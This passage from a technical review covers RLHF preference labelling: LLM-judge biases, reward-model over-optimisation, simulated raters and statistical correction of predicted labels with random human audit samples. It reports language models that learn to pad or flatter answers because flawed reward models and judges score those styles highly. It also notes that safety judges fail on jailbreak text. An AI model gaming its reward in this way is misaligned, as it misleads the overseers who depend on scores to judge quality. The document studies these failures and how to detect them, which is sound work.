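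Finally, disagreeing with the model should take no more work than agreeing. Asking for a written reason only when the rater rejects the model's choice would probably have the same effect as the requirement to enter a corrected figure had in *Bias in the Loop*. Asking for a reason whichever response the rater chooses removes that incentive to agree and may bring some of the gains that McDonnell and colleagues found.

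### Training on the reasons

A reason can record why one response won, which a label alone does not. Reasons should help most on questions of taste, where models tend to fail by applying the wrong standard.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, trained language-model judges on the one- or two-sentence reasons that human annotators wrote for their choices. The usual method has the judge write its reasoning and a verdict, then rewards the whole text if the verdict matches the label. This gives the words that choose a standard, such as clarity, the same credit as the words that apply it.

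Their method runs the same model twice over the judge's text. One copy, the teacher, has the annotator's reason in its prompt, and the other, the student, does not. At each position in the text, both copies give probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is the average over positions of

KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities).

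The signal is strongest where the judge chooses its criteria. Tokens that name or define a criterion made up 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the loss. In one example, the annotator had written that a response "correctly includes" something, and the teacher gave the token "Correctness" a probability of 97% where the student was uncertain.

Hong and colleagues found that training on positions where the annotator's reason makes the teacher much more certain than the student can teach the judge to memorise a particular word. They therefore drop these positions and keep those where the reason leads the teacher to spread its probability over more words. In one example about a story, the student gave an 83% probability to originality as the next standard. The annotator's reason stressed verifiable facts, so the teacher spread its probability over several words, including "Correctness"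 and "Fidelity".

Judges trained with reasons beat judges trained only on verdicts by 2 to 9 percentage points on the subjective categories tested, while verdict-only training remained competitive on objective ones. This fits the idea that reasons mainly help a judge pick the right standard. But the two approaches also use different training methods, which may account for some of the gain.

Ye and colleagues use only people's choices and have the model write the reasons. The model judges each pair of responses eight times, and they match judgments that agree with the human label with ones that don't. If every judgment favours the same response, they use hints to make the model write a case for each response in turn. They then use DPO to train the model to favour the judgments that agree with the label. The resulting judge predicted people's choices better than a reward model trained on the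 same data, and its reasons became more accurate. However, the method sorts judgments only by verdict, so a judgment that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still counts as a good example.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add machine-written reasons to the data for training the language model itself. A model sees the prompt, both responses and the winner, and explains why the winner is better. Their loss for each comparison adds a term to DPO's:

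−ln P(the winner beats the loser) − γ · ln π(reason | prompt, winner and loser).

The new term trains the language model π to produce the explanation, and γ sets the term's weight. Training with this term matched ordinary DPO with as little as a third of the data. With the same amount of data, it raised the win rate over the starting model by 8 to 9 percentage points. The trained models were also less prone to long-windedness, and their responses became much shorter when the explanations mentioned conciseness.

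Model-written reasons can steer what a language model learns as well as help it learn. The model that writes them is given the rater's choice, so its reasons justify that choice but may not match the rater's own. If a rater prefers the shorter reply for its tone and the written reason cites its brevity, training will push the language model towards brevity. If a tired rater clicks on the wrong response, the language model will be trained on both the wrong label and an argument for it.

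## How errors in predicted preferences spread through the loop

Language models that predict preferences, like inconsistent raters, make errors that lean in one direction and mislead a reward model.

### The biases of model judges

A judge may favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing them each pair of responses in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away, and the small Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away, so it picked one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, yet both had a position bias of more than 12 points, so repeating the same prompt does not reveal the bias.

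Swapping the order of the two answers exposes a judge's position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that they favoured the first position in every language and on every criterion. On overall quality, the judges picked whichever answer came first in both orders for 16.4% of pairs, and whichever came second for 5.4%. A developer can treat these contradictory verdicts as undecided and send the pairs to people.

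Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders of the answers does not remove length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. On LLMBar, where the worse response looks better, this averaging lowered the judges' agreement with people from 48.3% to 45.6%. Mukherjee and Sitaram explain that position bias had been partly hiding the length bias.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) measured such preferences directly by having a model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the four reward models tested contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was only about 15% for formatting, because people liked lists too, but more than half for jargon and vagueness. Language-model judges preferred the flattering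 version 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

Length bias now varies a lot between judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. That test used ordinary pairs, in which length varies along with everything else, so it could miss a preference that shows up only when the content is the same. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did. How much a judge should favour length also depends on the data. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred responses tended to be wordier in one reference dataset and less wordy in another.

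Judges can also be biased about their own writing, which matters when one model both writes and labels the responses. A judge that picks its own answers may write better ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore used only pairs that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of ten. They counted how often each judge picked its own response in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it picked a given response from another model in comparable pairs. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, the figures were 74% and 43%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 23 points against its own responses. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it and three showed no clear bias. The measure depends on how the two scoring models judge quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026),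 on medical answers, instead compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other models give that answer.

Corrections for these biases help only in part:

- Having the judge compare responses on five separate qualities and take the majority cut self-preference by 31.5% on average.
- Retraining reward models on examples in which the exaggerated version loses lowered their rate of contradicting people from 39.4% to 32.5%.
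- Switching off a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another, cut position bias by 33% to 54% in Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests. Switching off random heads cut it by about 3%.
- Removing the part of the activations that represents length eliminated the length bias, but the judges agreed with people no more often than before.

### Confident errors that no person sees

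In a loop that routes comparisons by confidence, people see only the pairs the predictor is unsure about. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, accepts the predictor's labels for the 8,000 it is confident about, and has people label the other 2,000. If 10% of the confident predictions are wrong, and all of those errors favour the longer answer, 800 labels that wrongly favour the longer answer enter training without human review.

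Sending the doubtful pairs to human raters improves accuracy, the usual measure. If the predictor alone would get 40% of those pairs wrong, it would make 1,600 errors across all pairs. Perfect raters would remove half of these errors and raise accuracy from 84% to 92%, but the remaining 800 errors would all be in the same direction.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures this risk as the share of a judge's errors that it makes with at least 90% confidence. In this example, the share is half. A low share means a confidence threshold can catch most errors. It can also mean that the judge is rarely confident, in which case the developer can accept few of its labels.

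The 800 errors probably fall on similar pairs. Suppose they all fall among 1,000 pairs in which both answers are correct but the longer one is padded. People would choose the shorter answer in 900 of these pairs. The predictor gets 800 of those wrong, so its labels favor the padded answer in 900 of the 1,000 pairs. The table shows the score gap that a reward model would learn under the Bradley–Terry model if padding were the only difference between the answers.

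| Labels on the padded pairs | Shorter answer wins | Learned score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| What people prefer | 90% | +2.2 |
| 10% of labels wrong at random | 82% | +1.5 |
| 800 labels wrong, all favouring the longer answer | 10% | −2.2 |
| The same, plus 50 correct human labels | 14% | −1.8 |

Random errors weaken the preference, while one-sided errors reverse it, even though only 8% of all labels are wrong. The last row assumes that the 2,000 pairs people labelled included 50 more padded pairs, and that people again chose the shorter answer 90% of the time, but 50 more pairs are too few to change the outcome.

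*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same distinction for human raters whose condition affects their choices. A result in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to contradict it. Reward models trained on labels with a "systematic shift" scored 80.8% to 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for a model trained on clean labels. But the paper treats the shift as a calibration error, which differs from an error tied to a feature such as length. A model could also score well on a broad benchmark while preferring the worse response in one kind of pair.

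A reward model may exaggerate even a slight bias in its training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one response contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. The trained models relied on such features much more heavily. Across the five features, the correlation between feature and choice averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people judging the rewritten pairs.

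Mukherjee and Sitaram tested how wrong labels affect the model trained on them. They labelled the same LLMBar pairs in different ways and used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. A judge's labels, which were right 53% of the time, produced a model that favoured the better response in 46% of test pairs. The model trained on the correct labels favoured it in 83%. The test had only 80 pairs, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

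### The next round

In the padded-answer example, the reward model starts the next round giving the padded answer an 86% chance of winning. If the cutoff is 80%, the developer accepts this prediction and records the padded answer as the winner, so it wins 100% of the time in the new labels. A reward model trained on those labels will be even more confident that the padded answer wins. The same step makes a majority preference look unanimous. Storing the probability instead of the winner would stop the confidence from growing, but the reward model would still favor the padded answer.

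Active learning does not correct these errors, because it picks pairs using the same reward model. The members of an ensemble have all learned from the same labels, so they agree, and the expected information gain for padded pairs is close to zero. A human label favoring the shorter answer would produce a gradient of magnitude 0.86 on the score gap, compared with 0.14 for a label that confirms the prediction. But neither the selection rule nor the router will send these pairs to a human. Training also teaches the language model to pad its answers, so over time, fewer pairs contain a short answer that a rater could choose.

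Something similar has happened in a real system that labelled payment records rather than preferences. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026) used two models to match 2,000 records, already labelled by experts, to merchants or mark them as having no match on the list. The system accepted a label only when both models gave it, subject to confidence thresholds, and set the other records aside for review. It accepted 1,633 labels, and 96.9% of them were right.

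For 46 of the 51 wrong labels accepted without review, both models had missed a match. None of the 46 were among the 367 records queued for review. Raising the confidence threshold for a match from 0.80 to 0.86 added 40 more wrong labels, because a low-confidence match counted as "no match". Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers need to sample the accepted labels as well as the disputed ones.

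Another approach is to stop relying on the predictor's own confidence. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, found that a judge's stated confidence did not predict its actual error. He instead fitted a small regression to existing expert labels to estimate how far to trust the judge on each item. With the same number of labels, sending experts the items with the most reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than sending those with the most total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did as well, so a developer may not need the regression.

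### Shared blind spots

A second model may repeat the first one's confident errors instead of catching them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this on scoring against written criteria in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. For each decision model, they collected its 84 most confident errors on criteria with graded levels. Three language models repeated the first decision model's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive language models repeated the errors nearly as often.

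Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. The first model made 72 confident errors on items with several raters, and in 62 of these cases the raters disagreed with each other. Passing doubtful items from a decision model to one of the three language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

Agreement between models can still help identify more reliable labels. In a small test on grammar corrections, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) found that labels matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time when three models agreed and 57.9% of the time when they split. But more than a fifth of the unanimous labels differed from the human consensus, and a developer who filters by agreement would train on them.

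Cao and colleagues' data suggest that a second model is most likely to help in judging factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of their comparisons of individual attributes, such as which response was more specific. Their disagreements therefore come largely from weighing the same observations differently, and a second model may add little that the first has missed. On factual accuracy, however, these judges agreed only 64.2% of the time, so a second opinion is more likely to be independent there.

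The risk is greatest when one model does several jobs. A model that gives no weight to humour will not ask about it or consider it when predicting people's choices. If the same model also plays the rater in an experiment, its answers will ignore humour too, so the questions will look informative and the predictions accurate. The shopping-assistant experiment had this weakness, since GPT-4 both asked the questions and played the customer. If the model also writes justifications, raters who copy its verdicts will introduce the same error into the human labels.

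Judges can also fail on inputs unlike those that developers tested them on. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests areas such as maths and coding. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was 66%, while the best judges scored about 96%, so newer models have reduced this problem on standard tests. Judges still struggle with deliberately difficult inputs. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites research in which judges of harmfulness did little better than guessing on text from attempts to break a model's safeguards. In Lyu and Rahmani's own study, a model had to classify 200 prompts in a fixed format. It failed to follow the format on eight, all harmful prompts about self-harm. A pipeline that drops unreadable outputs would have lost these examples, which come from one of the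 areas where labels matter most.

Training can give the language model a style that is unfamiliar to the judge, even if the judge did well on the starting model's answers.

### Training against a flawed reward model

The last step of the loop amplifies whatever the reward model got wrong. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the language model that best meets the RLHF objective:

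π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ).

The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. As before, λ sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Suppose the reference model pads 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores padded answers 1.8 points too high relative to short ones, as in the last row of the table. The padded share rises to about 61% with λ = 1 and about 91% with λ = 0.5. A reward model that had learned people's actual preference would have cut it to 0.3%. Lowering λ makes the trained model follow the reward model more closely, which helps when the scores are accurate but also increases the damage from errors in them.

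Researchers call the damage over-optimisation. *CAPE* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which reward-model scores kept rising during training while true quality fell. A developer who watches only the scores will miss the decline in quality.

Correcting one known bias can push training towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of length. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

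They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or gone too far. To find out, a developer has to measure several features at once in the responses that the model writes after training. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that correcting for length left a bias on a second feature in place, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites research in which corrections for length often went too far and hurt performance.

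Updating the reward model during training limits over-optimisation, because the rater soon sees pairs that contain the exaggerated style. This is one advantage of Asghari and colleagues' constant updating. But the correction works only if the rater's judgment is independent of the reward model. If the predictor labels those pairs with confidence, its labels will favour the style that it helped to create.

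An accurate reward model may not be enough either. Buyl and colleagues found that fine-tuned reward models could match people's priorities, but language models trained with RLHF did not necessarily end up with those priorities.

### What simulated raters can show

Most of the measured gains from active learning in RLHF come from experiments with simulated raters, including the largest, a tenfold saving reported by Asghari and colleagues. They used the same simulator to make the training choices and to score the finished models, so the win rate measures how well each method learned that simulator's preferences, including any bias towards length or style that people do not share. Exploiting such a bias in training would have raised the win rate.

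The simulator is also easier to learn from than people in some ways. It turns its scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which the learner's reward model also assumes. It has one set of preferences, its noise follows a known formula, and it doesn't get tired. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the nine-billion-parameter models it trains, so its choices are more complex than those models can easily represent. That makes the test harder, but a complex rater may not be similar to a human one. For instance, Melikidze and colleagues' simulated rater often disagreed with human labels.

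Still, researchers can use these experiments to answer questions that would be hard to study with human raters. A simulated rater can judge any pair that a method selects, whereas a recorded dataset has labels only for the pairs that people saw. Every method gets the same rater, so differences in results come from the methods rather than from differences between raters. Researchers can also repeat a run with a different random seed to see how much the results vary. Simulation makes trial and error affordable, which is how Asghari and colleagues developed their methods. Comparing four methods with 200,000 choices each would cost at least $800,000 in human labels at $1 per label.

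The ranking of methods is more likely to hold for human raters than the size of the gain is. Suppose real raters guess on 10% of random pairs but on 40% of the pairs that an active learner selects, because those are harder to judge. Guessing on a share g of pairs shrinks the signal in the labels by a factor of 1 − g, so the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − g)² times as many labels. It then needs 1.2 times as many for random pairs and 2.8 times as many for selected ones, which reduces a tenfold saving in labels to about 4.4-fold. If the selected pairs are easier to judge, as participants found in the robot experiments that chose questions by information gain, the saving could grow.

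Because most of the preference labels are used in training, developers could run a cheaper test by training with a simulated rater and then having people compare the finished models' responses. At $1 per label, one comparison on each of Asghari and colleagues' 1,000 evaluation prompts would cost about $1,000 per model. This would not show how the methods perform when people also supply the training labels, but it would show whether people also prefer the model that wins under the simulated rater.

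## Correcting predictions with a random sample of human labels

If people label only the comparisons a predictor is unsure about, they miss its confident errors, and a second model often makes the same errors. To find these errors, a developer can send people a random sample of comparisons, regardless of the predictor's confidence. The developer can also use this sample to correct figures computed from predicted labels, such as how often one language model's responses beat another's.

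### False conclusions from uncorrected labels

Social scientists use language models to label large numbers of texts, and then test hypotheses on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

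When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, the risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Newer models probably do better, but accuracy alone gave little protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels that scored 96% on a standard accuracy measure still led to them 16% of the time.

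"LLM hacking" refers to the freedom researchers have in choosing a model and a prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination that Baumann and colleagues tried produced a significant result.

A developer who compares two language models runs the same risk. If a judge's bias toward model A's style adds six points to A's win rate, a true win rate of 47% is measured as 53%, and the worse model appears better.

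### Adding the average difference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to remove this kind of bias without having people label everything. The method averages the predictions over a large set, then subtracts their average error on a random sample that people have also labelled. Survey statisticians have long called the version for averages the difference estimator.

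Suppose a judge compares responses from models A and B on 10,000 prompts and picks A 62% of the time. The developer draws another 400 prompts at random from the same source and has both people and the judge compare the responses. On these, the judge picks A 61% of the time and people pick A 55% of the time. The judge therefore overstates A's win rate by about six points, and the corrected estimate is

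62% − (61% − 55%) = 56%.

The size of the judge's bias does not matter, because the subtraction removes it. What matters is how much the judge's error varies from pair to pair. The 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(s²_d/n + s²_f/N),

where s²_d is the variance of the difference between prediction and human label, s²_f is the variance of the predictions, n is 400 and N is 10,000.

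Suppose the judge and people disagree on 40 of the 400 pairs (10%), and the judge picks A in 32 of them and B in 8. The variance s²_d is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.096, and s²_f is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236, so the interval is 56% plus or minus 3.2 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 55% plus or minus 4.9 points. It would take about 935 human labels to match the narrower interval without the judge.

If the judge and people disagree on 25% of the pairs, the interval widens to plus or minus 5.0 points. Combining the 400 human labels with 10,000 predictions then gives an estimate only as precise as one from about 387 human labels alone, so adding the predictions has made the estimate slightly worse. In this example, the predictions improve the estimate only when the disagreement rate is below about 24%.

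The guarantee holds only if the 400 pairs are a random draw from the same source as the 10,000 and the judge was not trained on the 400 human labels. A judge trained on them will make fewer mistakes on the sample than elsewhere, so the correction will be too small.

### Weighting the predictions

Disagreement above 24% is common. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests, judges matched human choices between chatbot answers about 70% of the time. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the predictions a weight, λ. The estimate becomes

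human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, 55% + (62% − 61%) = 56%. With λ = 0 it ignores the judge and gives 55%. The best value is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(f)),

where Y is the human label and f is the prediction. The covariance in the numerator measures how closely the two move together, so λ is near zero when the judge's choices reveal little about people's. The developer estimates λ from the same 400 labels. With large samples, the result is never less precise than human labels alone.

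| Disagreement between judge and people | Best λ | 400 labels are worth, without weighting | 400 labels are worth, with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 935 | about 1,060 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 387 | about 520 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 324 | about 470 |

The last row is probably closest to what a developer can expect when judges compare chatbot answers, and its gain is modest. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) reports savings of about this size when estimating win rates between language models. The paper proves that the share of human labels saved equals the square of the correlation between human and predicted preferences. Off-the-shelf judges saved up to 12.2% of the labels, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. Judges fine-tuned on existing human votes about other language models saved up to 24.8%, which implies about 0.50.

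A developer can also use the formula and a small pilot sample to forecast the saving before paying for the rest of the human labels. A judge that outputs a probability rather than a winner can help, because the probability separates near-ties from clear wins.

Even with a corrected estimate, a developer may be unable to tell which model is better. Baumann and colleagues tested two correction methods, and both brought false positives down to the intended rate. But they also made researchers miss real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Small human samples give wide intervals, and the uncorrected labels had made the estimates look more certain than they were. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels.

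### Asking more often where the predictor is doubtful

A random sample spends many human labels on pairs that the predictor already gets right. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each pair its own chance π of going to a person, which is higher where the predictor is less sure. A pair that no person sees contributes its prediction f. A pair that a person labels contributes

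f + (Y − f)/π.

The estimate is the average over all pairs. Dividing by π corrects for the uneven sampling. If a pair had a 3% chance of selection, its error represents the errors on about 33 similar pairs. A plain average of the human labels would give too much weight to the doubtful pairs, which are sampled more often.

Suppose a developer can pay for 400 human labels on 10,000 pairs. The predictor is 95% accurate on 8,000 of the pairs and 70% accurate on the other 2,000, and its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Uniform random sampling gives every pair a 4% chance of being labeled. For two-way choices, Zrnic and Candès start by making each pair's chance proportional to the predictor's doubt, which gives 2% for the confident pairs and 12% for the doubtful ones. They then mix this rule with uniform sampling. An equal mix gives 3% and 8%, so people label about 240 confident pairs and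 160 doubtful ones.

The mixing matters here even though the confidence scores are perfect, because labeling chances strictly proportional to the error rate would give exactly the same precision as random sampling. Zrnic and Candès prove that the best chance is proportional to the typical size of the error, which is the square root of the error rate when a label is either right or wrong. That gives chances of 3.1% and 7.6%, close to the equal mix. With either these chances or the equal mix, the 400 labels are worth about 480 random ones.

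Zrnic and Candès report saving over 80% of the labels in some experiments, compared with using human labels alone. Part of that saving therefore comes from using predictions rather than from choosing which labels to collect.

Every pair needs a nonzero chance of being labeled by a person, because weighting cannot correct for pairs that are never sampled. An ordinary confidence router never sends people the pairs whose predictions it accepts, so its human labels cannot be used to audit those predictions.

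### When the confidence scores are wrong

Suppose the predictor reports 99.5% confidence on the 8,000 confident pairs but is only 90% accurate on them. If each pair's chance of being labeled is proportional to the predictor's stated doubt, that chance is about 0.3% for the confident pairs and 19% for the others. People then label about 25 confident pairs and 375 doubtful ones, even though the confident pairs contain 800 of the 1,400 errors.

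Each error that people find among the confident pairs counts for 320 pairs and moves the estimated win rate by 3.2 points. They would typically find two or three, but there is an 8% chance that they find none, in which case the estimate leaves out the confident errors and its interval is misleadingly narrow. The method is still correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate has a margin of about 10 points either way, compared with 3.7 for random sampling. An equal mix of the two sampling rules reduces the margin to 4.1.

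Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mix from data:

1. People label an initial batch of items, whatever the predictor's confidence.
2. These labels show roughly how large the predictor's errors are on different kinds of item.
3. The method considers a range of sampling rules between the doubt-based one and random sampling, all with the same expected number of labels.
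4. It picks the rule with the smallest variance in the worst case, allowing for the error estimates from step 2 to be wrong by a set amount.

When the initial batch is small, the allowance for error is large and the method stays close to random sampling. As the error estimates improve, it moves towards the doubt-based rule. Of three ways to blend the two rules, a geometric one worked best on a survey of US voters. It multiplies powers of the two rules' sampling probabilities, and halfway between the rules, the blended probability is proportional to the square root of the stated doubt. That square-root rule is the best one in the calibrated example, which may partly explain why the geometric blend did well.

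Li and colleagues also tested the method on GPT-4o's labels for political leaning, politeness and misinformation, using the model's stated confidence. Sampling by confidence alone often gave wide intervals, while the robust version was essentially never worse than either of the rules it blends. A poorly chosen allowance can still leave the rule too close to random sampling or too far from it.

Other studies also found that confidence-based sampling can perform poorly. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran Zrnic and Candès's voter-survey experiment with different mixes of random and confidence-based sampling, and purely random sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the equal mix. They found a similar pattern on three other datasets. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted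 Inference via OPAL*, call the original approach brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy, and instead learn a smooth sampling rule from the data.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of sequential active inference, which goes through items in a fixed order and cannot return to one it skipped. The paper's method picks each new item from everything still unlabelled and updates the predictor as labels arrive. It was more efficient than the sequential version in the vast majority of tests on eight datasets, but simpler baselines such as random sampling sometimes did better.

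The possible gain from uneven sampling was only about a fifth in the calibrated example, and the possible loss from bad confidence scores was much larger. A developer who has not tested a predictor's confidence scores should probably start with a random audit sample, which also provides the data for that test.

### Checking while labels arrive

Developers often want to stop paying for labels as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary 95% interval is unreliable when used this way, because each look at the results is another chance to be misled. If two models are equally good and a developer checks the results at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of wrongly finding a winner at least once is about 19%, not 5%.

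*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives intervals that remain valid however often the developer looks at the results and whenever they stop collecting labels. The method combines the outputs of several LLM judges, which may be biased, and gives every item at least a minimum chance of a human check. It selects items at random until it has at least 30 human labels, then estimates which items' labels are hardest to predict and selects those more often.

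On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to narrow the interval to a total width of 10 points, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. Being able to stop at any time requires many more labels. A developer who fixes the sample size in advance and checks the result only once can get a 95% interval of that width from about 384 random human labels, without any predictions.

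The guarantee assumes that the items keep coming from the same source, so a developer who audits a whole RLHF run needs a fresh sample of human labels in each round.

### Auditing the labels in a training set

Researchers can use the same sampling to check a training set before training a reward model on it. In the earlier case, 800 of the 8,000 accepted predictions wrongly favour a padded answer over a shorter one. Checking a random 400 of the 8,000 would find about 40 errors, which would put the error rate between roughly 7% and 13%.

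The error rate alone would not show whether the errors lean one way, so the developer should also compare how often the predictor and people choose answers with a particular feature, such as length, flattery or coming first in the prompt. About 50 of the 400 audited pairs would include a padded answer, which the predictor would favour in about 45 of them and people in about 5. That gap of 80 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the audit would clearly expose the reversal.

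In the earlier example, adding 50 correct human labels to the training data barely changed the reward model. The same labels can do more as a correction. The PPI++ paper applies the idea to the loss that a model minimises, as well as to averages. For a reward model, the corrected loss would be

average loss on the predicted labels + average over the audit sample of (loss on the human label − loss on the predicted label).

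The predicted labels favour the shorter answer in 10% of the padded pairs. The audit adds 80 points, raising this to 90%. The learned score gap then becomes +2.2 in favour of the shorter answer, which matches people's preference. Even at the unfavourable end of the margin, the gap would be about +1.3.

The theory applies directly if the reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, because fitting the Bradley–Terry model is then a logistic regression. It does not cover a large network whose parameters are all trained. Such a network could memorise the few hundred audited pairs, so the developer would need further human labels to check the result. If the audit shows that predictions are poor for one kind of pair, a simpler response is to remove those pairs or have people relabel them.

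### What the sample cannot correct

The correction applies only to averages. In the win-rate example, the developer learns that A wins about 56% of comparisons, but not which of the judge's 10,000 verdicts are wrong. The corrected average can also be accurate for the whole set but wrong for parts of it. If a judge overstates A's win rate by ten points on coding questions and understates it by ten points on an equal number of writing questions, the overall correction is about zero.

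Random samples can also miss rare failures. If 20 of 10,000 labels share a serious fault, a random check of 400 has a 44% chance of including none of them. Developers worried about a particular kind of pair, such as responses to prompts about self-harm, should sample it separately at a higher rate.

Errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected estimate. If raters favour confident-sounding answers, the correction biases the estimate the same way. Showing raters the predictor's verdict before they choose is a greater problem. Suppose the predictor's estimate is 62%, and raters deciding for themselves would give 56%. If raters copy the predictor 80% of the time, the measured difference shrinks from 6 points to 1.2, and the corrected estimate is 60.8%. The confidence interval also narrows, because copying reduces disagreement. Audit raters should therefore see neither the predicted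 label nor a justification for it.

When groups of raters differ, there may be no single correct average to estimate, even if their labels are accurate. Mehrotra and colleagues estimate a separate average for each group and collect more human labels from groups whose ratings the model predicts badly. They tested this on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, aiming for intervals that contain a group's true average at least 90% of the time. For offensiveness, intervals from GPT-5.2's ratings alone contained the true average 12% of the time, averaged over three age groups. Both random and targeted human samples raised this to 95%.

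Targeted sampling reduced error for the hardest group but increased it for the others. For people aged 50 and over, the average error on politeness fell from 13.6 points with random sampling to 11.2 with targeted. Across all three age groups, the average error rose from 6.4 to 7.1 for politeness and from 3.9 to 6.0 for offensiveness. The human samples were also small, with an average of only 9 politeness ratings from people aged 50 and over under random sampling and 12 under targeted sampling. A developer who wants reliable figures for a minority of raters has to recruit enough of them, because more predictions cannot replace their labels.
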